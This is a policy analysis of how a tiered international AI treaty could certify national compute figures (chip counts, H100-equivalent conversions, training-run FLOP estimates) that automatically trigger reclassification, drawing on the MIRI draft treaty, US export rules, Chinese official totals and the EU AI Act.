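# Who certifies the data behind automatic reclassification in an AI treaty

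## Capability tiers, automatic thresholds and the need for a certifier

A tiered AI treaty would group countries into tiers by their level of artificial intelligence capability and give all countries in a tier the same duties. No such treaty is in force. A country with a few hundred AI chips might only have to name a contact point and submit a yearly report. A country whose companies train the largest models might have to license training runs (the long computations that produce a model), admit inspectors and control its chip exports. A single set of duties for all countries would either burden the first country needlessly or require too little of the second.

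Some treaties already divide their members into classes. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), for example, sets different obligations for nuclear-weapon states and all other members. But whether a state has nuclear weapons is close to a yes-or-no question, while AI capability comes in degrees and changes from year to year. A tiered AI treaty therefore needs repeated measurements of capability.

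Ideally, an automatic threshold would be based on a measurement of what a country's AI systems can do. Tests of finished models looked too weak for this when Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The UK's AI Security Institute had itself warned that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Most treaty proposals use computation instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer limits based on capability. They use computation as a proxy because, they point out, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

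That reasoning is about single training runs. By inference, it also suggests using a national figure for whole states, perhaps the computing capacity on a state's territory or the size of its largest training run. Capacity could be measured in H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), and training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps.

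### What makes a move automatic

Suppose a treaty sets the line between its middle and top tiers at one million H100-equivalents (an invented number), and a state in the middle tier grows past it. The treaty could require a vote of the parties or the state's fresh consent before moving it up. Automatic reclassification requires neither. The state moves up because its figure crossed a fixed line, and it consents only once, when it joins the treaty.

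The main argument for automatic reclassification is that it is faster than a vote and harder to obstruct. A state facing heavier duties has good reason to stall a vote, and a large state can probably do so for years. Under an automatic rule, though, the dispute shifts to the figure that triggers reclassification. If the threshold lies between the state's own count of 980,000 and someone else's count of 1,040,000, a difference of about 6 per cent, whoever chooses between the counts decides whether inspectors come.

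A fixed line also gives states a reason to arrange their affairs around it. Scher and colleagues plainly expect this, since their draft forbids parties to split up or reassign chips so that a large cluster no longer meets the definition of one. (That rule concerns clusters, but a state sitting just under a national line would face the same temptation.)

The thresholds will also have to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take roughly 10^23 in two years, and a threshold set for today's models would miss later ones that are just as capable. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the suggested remedies range from a yearly meeting of the parties in Geneva to a revision every couple of months. Lowering a threshold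 can move a state into a higher tier just as raising the state's figure can, so the power to revise thresholds also matters, though it is separate from the power to certify data.

### Four acts that different bodies can perform

People use "certify" loosely for everything that happens between a count of chips and a legal duty. At least four separate acts sit in there:

1. Supplying the figure. If the state supplies it, the figure is a declaration. An outside estimate can serve as well.
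2. Checking it, for instance by inspecting data centres or comparing the figure with trade records.
3. Declaring it official. This is certification in the strict sense: the act that makes one figure, out of several that may be in circulation, the one that counts.
4. Determining the tier, which means formally finding that the certified figure puts the state in a given class.

The state above declares 980,000, but inspectors visit and arrive at 1,040,000. This has no legal effect yet, because there are two figures and the treaty requires one. The state stays in the middle tier if it has the right to certify the figure, and moves up if the inspectors have that right. The determination that follows may be pure arithmetic, or a council may be able to hear objections and grant a delay, which would bring back some of the politics that automatic rules were meant to remove.

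The third act is separate from checking. An inspector can report a discrepancy for years without anyone having the authority to replace the state's number. Drafters can easily leave this act out because checking seems to include it.

Parts of the MIRI draft separate supplying data from checking and certifying it. Each party submits a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of entry into force and updates it at least every 90 days. Other parties check the registers through site visits, inventories and custody records, and a technical body coordinates the checks. Certification has a narrower role. A broken or surplus chip still counts as a working one until the technical body has coordinated the certification of its destruction. This rule settles in advance which count applies while the paperwork is missing, and it puts the burden on the state that wants the lower count.

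The same draft has a different procedure for training runs. The party reports a run before it starts, with an estimate of the total FLOP, so the run's initial classification as above or below a limit depends on the party's own forecast.

### The four candidates

A state could certify its own figure. It has the best access to the facts, through sales records, reporting laws and the police, and it would not have to show company secrets to foreigners. But it also gains the most from a low number, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

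A treaty secretariat, the permanent staff that administers an agreement on behalf of its parties, could collect declarations, question unusual ones and publish an official table. Because it works for all the parties, its table would have some authority. But a secretariat without inspectors has to rely largely on what states send it.

An independent technical body could check the data through inspections. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Scher and colleagues put the number of declared nuclear facilities under monitoring at more than 700. A milder version might review data much as the International Monetary Fund reviews national statistics. Both would depend on access that states are reluctant to give.

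Compute trackers are companies and research groups outside the treaty that estimate who holds how much AI computing capacity. Treaty drafters already rely on this kind of work. Scher and colleagues use data from Epoch AI, a research group, for the computation behind existing models, and they warn that only some of the estimates can be made with confidence because public data is lacking. Trackers can publish without any state's permission, but they have no authority over states.

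### What existing proposals provide

The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It offers little to build on here. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), its risk provisions apply to AI systems in general, and the eight jurisdictions in that study that negotiated or signed it took on no duty directed at general-purpose models by doing so.

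The unofficial drafts go much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, with negotiations to follow on an agency to enforce the ban. The MIRI draft of November 2025 would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times that limit.

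Both thresholds apply to training runs, not to states. A run of 10^23 FLOP needs approval wherever it takes place, and hosting it does not change a party's class. The draft does treat some states differently, but it identifies them by name, making the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues also suggest a "tiered approach" to bringing chips under monitoring, with tiers based on data centre size. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come first, within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 would follow in the next thirty days.

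The MIRI draft arguably has tiers in effect. A party with no cluster above the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring begins would have little to register or open to inspectors, while a party with hundreds of large data centres would host inspectors permanently. The burden grows with a party's holdings, and no one has to announce that a state has changed tier. This may work better than formal tiers for duties tied to a building or a training run. It works less well for duties that fall on a whole government, such as paying for the inspectorate or policing exports, which would be hard to assign without a national figure and a certifier for it.

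Scholefield and colleagues' proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty also sets a threshold for training computation. Developers above it would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. Here too, the threshold classifies development projects. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set two or three thresholds, with a middle band open only to a joint international laboratory and a ban above the highest threshold.

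*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four set thresholds for a ban, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread. The other four focus on verification and leave the threshold unspecified. If a treaty used such thresholds to sort states into tiers, that spread would matter far more than a 6 per cent dispute over a chip count, at least until negotiators agreed on a number. After that, the remaining disputes would be about the chip count.

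Existing proposals mostly just sketch who would do the verifying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up to the MIRI draft, describes the verifiers only as a group responsible for the task, for instance a technical body with staff from some signatory countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists plans for an agency modeled on the IAEA and for chip registries, and finds that the international proposals all depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

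*International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (Robert Trager and others, 2023) comes closer to addressing the question. Its certificate would cover a state's compliance with oversight standards, which means judging the state's rules rather than measuring its capability. None of the limits described here moves a state from one tier to another, so none comes with a certifier for a state's tier. The bodies in these drafts could certify tiers, but they would need a mandate to do so.

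### The state of the talks

Governments have agreed to much less than the drafts propose. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official passages from both governments. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage mentions data, inspections or limits.

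On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. When a reporter asked Trump what the "minimal" safeguards he favoured would be, he replied that he and Xi had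 not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

An incident channel is a reasonable place to start, and the staged plan in the MIRI paper also starts with confidence-building and transparency. But a capability tier needs an agreed definition and an agreed count, and the two governments have announced neither.

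The American position bears more directly on the choice of certifier. Ahead of the G20's December summit in Miami, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official had said Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. A new secretariat with powers over AI, or a new inspectorate, looks like the kind of body the official meant. Self-certification and outside trackers could go ahead without one, which may give them an advantage in negotiations regardless of the quality of their figures.

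Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude a more ambitious AI safety "compact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need both Washington and Beijing to agree, and few people know what form the compact would take, according to Politico reporting cited in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

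## What is counted: chips, computing capacity and training runs

Two inspectors could honestly arrive at the counts of 980,000 and 1,040,000 in the earlier example. They could agree on every serial number in a state's data centres but convert the chips into a common unit differently, or disagree about which chips belong to that state. More inspections will not settle such disputes, so drafters have to define the unit, the method for estimating a training run and the attribution rule for which state a chip or run counts towards. If they leave gaps, the certifier will fill them and, in doing so, decide some states' tiers.

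### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues set the H100-equivalent at 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but most AI chips run faster in them. The draft also gives the unit as a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP, a measure that US export controls use, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so for the H100 it is 989 × 16.

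The remaining examples keep the line of one million H100-equivalents and add a State A that holds 345,000 H100s and 200,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Lenovo Press lists the B200 at 2,250 TFLOP/s in FP16, so each one counts as about 2.27 H100s. The B200s come to about 455,000 H100-equivalents, so State A's total is about 800,000.

A real treaty would probably need a higher threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and that figure is now old. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that shipments of one chip family, the TPUs Broadcom supplies to Google, reached two million in the third quarter of 2026.

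Even State A's small sum depends on how one reads the datasheet. Lenovo's table gives a second FP16 figure for the B200, 4.5 petaFLOPS, which assumes sparsity (a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero). The MIRI formula excludes sparsity, so a state that copied this figure by mistake would double the weight of its B200s. The rating also varies with the machine that houses the chip. According to the vendor Exxact's specifications, chips of the B200's generation are about 11 per cent faster in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in its eight-chip servers.

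Here is State A's total for the same chips, calculated in four ways. The 4-bit and memory figures for the B200 come from Nvidia.

| Basis of comparison | One B200 counts as | State A's total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, eight-chip servers | 2.27 H100s | 800,000 |
| 16-bit speed, 72-chip racks | 2.53 H100s | 850,000 |
| 4-bit speed (8-bit for the H100, which has no 4-bit mode) | 4.55 H100s | 1,250,000 |
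| Memory capacity | 2.25 H100s | 795,000 |

The 4-bit row would put State A in the top tier, and it is a plausible case. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that the American lead in AI computing would be between 1.2 and 6.7 times if Nvidia's H200 were sold to China without restriction. One of the two factors behind that range was how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

New chips will make this worse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases H100-equivalents on 8-bit speed, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed. The choice makes no difference for State A's present chips, because the H100 and the B200 are both twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But Nvidia's preliminary specifications for its next generation, Rubin, list 4 petaFLOPS in FP16 and 17.5 in 8-bit formats, so one Rubin chip counts as about 4 H100s at 16 bits and nearly 9 at 8 bits. If State A bought 40,000 of them,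 its total would be about 960,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit terms and 1.15 million in 8-bit terms.

The MIRI definition seems to allow both answers. Its FP16 figure makes a Rubin chip worth 4 H100s, but the chip's TPP in 8-bit arithmetic is 140,000, almost nine times the H100's. If a treaty copied the definition, the certifier would have to choose between them, and State A's tier would depend on the choice. Under the draft's procedure for updating technical definitions, the head of the technical body proposes changes and any member of the governing council can veto them. If the same procedure applied to tiers, a council member could block a conversion factor that would move it up a tier.

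### Speed and memory

Operations per second measure how fast a chip can do arithmetic. The speed of running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read stored data. To produce text, the chip has to read the model's billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, again and again.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits. It has roughly 15 per cent of the H100's speed in FP16 but about 20 per cent more memory bandwidth. If State A added 300,000 of them, they would count as about 45,000 H100s by speed, bringing its total to 845,000 and leaving it in the middle tier. Counting by bandwidth would make them worth about 360,000 H100s, and State A would move up a tier with a total of 1.16 million. The discrepancy is smaller for the H200, which the Institute for Progress describes as essentially an H100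 with more memory. It counts as one H100-equivalent by speed, although it is better at running large models.

Scher and colleagues choose speed because they think it matters more than memory for training. That seems right for a treaty that mainly limits training. A treaty should give memory more weight if it also matters how many copies of a capable model a state can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for this purpose by speed, memory and communication between chips. The MIRI draft also uses memory, since any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s, comes under monitoring however slow it is.

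A January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China requires exporters to report TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, the bandwidth between chips and peak power, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. A treaty could require the same measurements, but an automatic threshold still needs a single number, or a formula that combines several. It is probably safest for states to declare chips by model and quantity, as the MIRI register requires, and for the certifier to convert them to the treaty's unit, so that anyone can recalculate the totals when the unit changes.

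### Estimating a training run

A treaty could instead classify states by their largest training run, measured in total operations (FLOP) rather than operations per second. The MIRI draft counts operations in the format the developer used or converts them to FP16, whichever gives the higher number. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, so a developer cannot halve its total by switching to a shorter format.

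There are two common ways to estimate the total. One works from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training software works out how to correct it. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses about 37 billion parameters for each one, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure in the MIRI draft. The model has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only a small part of them at a time. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times too much, so a treaty should specify which parameters count.

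The other method works from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For 100,000 H100s that run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), the sum is:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 300 times the MIRI draft's limit on training runs, and it takes a tenth of the chips that would put a state in the top tier by capacity. States could therefore be sorted quite differently depending on whether the treaty counts training runs or capacity. A small state that puts all its chips into one project might train a leading model, while a larger one uses its capacity to run chatbots.

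Utilisation is the weak point in the hardware method. At 30 per cent utilisation the same run comes to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50 per cent to 3.8 × 10^26. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating utilisation from a workload and a cluster's specifications as an open research problem. A state that wants a lower figure can therefore claim that its chips ran inefficiently, and an inspector may struggle to disprove it.

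The EU's rules for general-purpose models accept either method, but in a treaty the choice would partly depend on who does the estimating. A developer knows its model's parameter and token counts, while an outsider is more likely to know the size of the data centre and how long it ran. A certifier with both sets of data can compare the results, though some gap is normal. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula leaves out the computation used for attempts that the developer discards, while the hardware method includes it.

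The certifier also has to know where a run begins and ends. The MIRI definition covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after the initial stage, and applies that limit to all further training of models that predate the agreement. It does not specify whether to count the computation another model uses to generate the training data, which could be a large share of the total.

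### Location, owner or user

Suppose a data centre in State B has 250,000 H100-equivalents. A company from State C owns the chips, and a developer from State A rents all of them. Another 800,000 H100-equivalents are in State A, where that state's own companies own and use them.

- If location decides, the data centre counts towards State B.
- If ownership decides, it counts towards State C.
- If use decides, it counts towards State A, which now has 1.05 million and moves up a tier.

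Without an agreed rule, each of the three governments can reasonably argue that the data centre belongs to one of the others, and it may not be counted in any country's total. Epoch AI avoids the problem by keeping separate datasets on chip owners, users and data centres. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the computing that a company uses as "distinct from" what it owns. If a treaty with a single threshold keeps three totals, it must say which one triggers reclassification.

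The MIRI draft leaves some of this open. It makes each party responsible for chip clusters within its jurisdiction, which most naturally means its territory, and for training runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. Either State A or State B could therefore be responsible for a run in the data centre above. This overlap does little harm in a ban, because either government can stop the run, but in a set of national totals the same computing would be counted twice.

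In an export rule of January 2025, the US government acknowledged that different companies may own a data centre, own the chips inside it, guard it and use the computing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule is also the nearest precedent for a national computing total. It sorted countries into three groups and capped the total processing performance (TPP) of each country in the middle group, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. The cap was based on location, but operators with a special US authorisation were exempt. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the totals were never tested in practice.

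The rule that replaced it in November 2026 shows why use matters. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes how Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand and train models there. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A count by location would leave out all of this rented capacity. If a state had 800,000 H100-equivalents at home and rented a quarter of its total abroad, the full figure would be about 1.07 million.

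On 16 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The limit equals about 758 Nvidia H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule combines the capacity of linked data centres, so splitting a contract between two connected sites does not avoid the limit.

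The rule identifies a Chinese user by the headquarters of the company or of its ultimate parent. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese, and a treaty that counted computing capacity by who uses it would need a similar test. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule when the customer changes. In a tiered treaty, a rental contract could therefore move a state across the threshold between tiers even if no chips move. State A might move up when its developer signs the contract and back down when it expires, so there is good reason to average use over a year.

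BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A 2023 rule did restrict chip exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't specify whether renting them out counted. BIS now says that it always did, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If a treaty's wording left the same gap, a certifier could move a state up a tier by reinterpreting an old phrase.

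Location is the easiest of the three to check, because an inspector can visit a building. To check use, someone has to see the operator's customer records. BIS expects suppliers to keep evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide it as a warning sign. BIS can insist on this because suppliers want to keep selling American chips. State A's government has no such leverage over an operator in State B, and it may not know how much computing its own companies rent there. It could declare 800,000 in good faith while a contract held in State B puts its total over the threshold.

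## Self-reporting by states

A state can declare only what its laws let it find out. Companies own most AI chips, and a company with no duty to report its holdings may refuse to disclose them or give a number that serves its interests. A state that certifies its own figure therefore needs domestic reporting laws before its first declaration is due.

### From the data centre to the treaty body

If a data centre in State A has 60,000 H100-equivalents, its operator must first send the government a count. This requires a statute that sets out who must report, above what size, how often and in what unit, with penalties for failing to report and a right to inspect records. If the treaty counts computing by user, the operator must also disclose its customers, and the law must also cover State A's companies when they rent capacity abroad.

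The government then combines these returns into one national figure. Some authority needs the power to collect data from other ministries, question odd entries and remove duplicate entries for chips that two companies both reported. Military computing is probably the hardest part, since a civilian ministry may have no right to see it.

Finally, the authority sends the figure to the treaty body. Sending only a total may require no further legislation. But governments usually promise companies confidentiality in return for their data, so sending a register of individual sites, like the one in the MIRI draft, requires an exception for the treaty body in the reporting law.

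### What the US government can compel

The United States nearly had the first of these laws. In October 2023 an executive order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of the largest models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024.

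The proposal for a permanent reporting duty took longer. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register more than ten months after the order. It would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A one-off survey could meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for a first register, but an ordinary rule probably could not.

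The rule would also have been a poor source for a national total. Its cluster threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed and half that at 8-bit speed, and the text does not specify which to use. The owners of twenty unconnected clusters of 50,000 H100s each, a million in total, would not have had to report any of them. The rule covered foreign branches of American companies, but apparently not subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

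Confidentiality would have been an obstacle too. Section 705 of the act prohibits disclosure of the companies' answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. Washington would have needed that determination or a new law to hand a site register to a treaty body.

None of this is in force. In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the executive order "now-repealed". A later president could probably revive the duty under the same act, as long as Congress keeps the act in force. But a duty that one president creates and the next removes is a weak basis for a treaty, so the treaty should require its parties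 to pass a statute.

According to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, does not require them to report to regulators. Some US states have passed incident-reporting laws, but incident reports do not include chip counts. The export rules described earlier produce chip data, but only for chips that leave the country. The United States therefore could not currently certify its total number of chips from mandatory reports.

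### China's published totals

China already publishes a national figure for what it calls intelligent computing, in EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave the totals for mid-2025 (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025) and March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). The National Data Administration published the year-end figure (Gao, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, 2026). The latest figure comes from a government press conference (Xinhua, *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇*, 2026). The last column divides each total by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s, assuming all four are FP16 figures without sparsity.

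| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | Format given | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | none | 800,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | none | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 | 2.21 million |

Xinhua reports growth of 177 per cent over the year to June 2026. This matches the increase from 788 to 2,185, so the June 2025 figure is presumably also in FP16.

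With the line at one million, China would have entered the top tier in the second half of 2025 on these self-reported numbers. But the totals are not broken down by chip model, and it is unclear whether they include sparsity. If they do, every figure in the last column should be halved, and China would cross the line in the second quarter of 2026 instead.

It is also hard to tell which chips the total includes. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese government research institute CAICT, separates intelligent computing from general-purpose computing and supercomputing. It describes services that pool GPUs, NPUs (processors designed for neural networks) and other chips, so the total probably includes Chinese processors as well as Nvidia's. Gao's summary applies "in use" to server racks, so it is unclear whether the computing total excludes idle machines. The figures describe capacity in China,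 so they presumably omit computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, but the reporting channels visible in official documents are partial. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invites operators to apply to join the city's platform and requires those that join to report the type and scale of their computing resources. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) provides for inspections of energy use at computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. A national plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to bring identifiers for public computing resources together on common platforms by 2026. Clusters that a company keeps for its own use may not appear on the city or national platforms.

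Lee and Hedlin point out that several Chinese agencies share oversight of AI. Two of them already publish computing totals, so China would have to decide which one represents it under a treaty.

### Self-reported status under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a number that a company reports about its own model already changes the model's legal status automatically, though the Act's system classifies models rather than states.

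The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in a class of models with systemic risk. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure:

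- The provider estimates the total computation before the main training run begins.
- If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. It gives the figure to two significant digits and explains its method.
- If the estimate is below, the provider keeps counting, and notifies the Commission if it learns that the total will cross the line after all.

No one has to certify the figure first. The model enters the class as soon as it meets the condition, even if the Commission has not yet read the notification. A provider can argue that its model is exceptionally weak for its size and does not belong in the class, but the provider has to prove this, and its duties continue in the meantime.

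The guidelines accept any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent of its reported estimate. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which requires no notification, for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the notification threshold. If a treaty allowed the same margin and set its threshold at one million H100-equivalents, no one could be confident which side of the threshold a state was on if it declared between about 770,000 and 1.43 million. At China's recent rate of growth, a state would pass through that range in around seven months, but at 20 per cent a year it would take more than three years. A treaty that counts installed chips can require much better accuracy, because counting chips does not involve guessing their utilisation.

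The Commission can designate a model without waiting for a notification, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same announcement describes a secure tool that a provider's staff can use to report violations.

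If a provider does not report that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the date of the crossing. A treaty could copy this, so that a state gains less from reporting late. Backdating would work for contributions to an inspectorate, which a state can pay late, but not for inspections that should already have taken place.

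Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model. These powers are for evaluating models, and it is less clear how much they would help reconstruct a past training run.

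The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set of requests dealt with safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required training-data summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. Some may have had no duty to publish yet, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, and had announced no finding of a breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل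 اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Neither set seems to have concerned the 10^25 threshold, so there is still little public evidence on whether companies estimate their computation honestly. Even a good record among companies would only partly apply to a treaty. The Commission can fine a company or take its model off the European market, whereas under a treaty a government does the reporting, and it also writes the domestic reporting law and can change it.

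### Reasons to report too little or too much

Self-certification is least reliable for states whose tier is in doubt, because a small misstatement can change their tier. A state with 1.04 million H100-equivalents can avoid every top-tier duty by under-reporting its total by a little over 40,000. It may not have to hide any chips, since a favourable conversion factor or a generous definition of "idle" could be enough. A state with 3 million would have to conceal two-thirds of its capacity, which outsiders would probably notice.

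States also have reasons to overstate their computing capacity. Gao reports that China's total ranks second in the world, and Chinese cities compete on the same measure. According to Lian (2026), Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, advertises 125,000 petaFLOPS, spends 128 million yuan a year on promoting the industry and wants to become a "world computing valley". The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100,000 petaFLOPS by 2027. Neither document suggests that officials inflated any figures, and I have no other evidence that they did.

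Still, officials with such targets have a motive to overcount, and if the national total adds up local returns, it includes any excess. Some of the capacity may also be little used. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that the use of AI data centres varied widely, and said that those led by local governments or state-owned investors in particular needed to deliver more.

A treaty could give states another reason to misreport their data. If the top tier came with seats on the governing council, a state just below the threshold might round its figures up to qualify.

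A government could publish a high figure at home and declare a low one abroad. But China would find it awkward to declare 900,000 H100-equivalents after announcing 2.2 million, unless it changed the definition. Totals that governments publish before a treaty exists are useful because no treaty duties depend on them yet. Governments can still publish false totals, as Greece and Argentina once did with their economic statistics.

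### The case for self-reporting

Self-reporting takes little work. BIS estimated that its 2024 rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds, so each would spend about 330 hours on average if all 15 reported. A full national count would take more work because it would have to include many smaller operators, but it would need no foreign inspectors.

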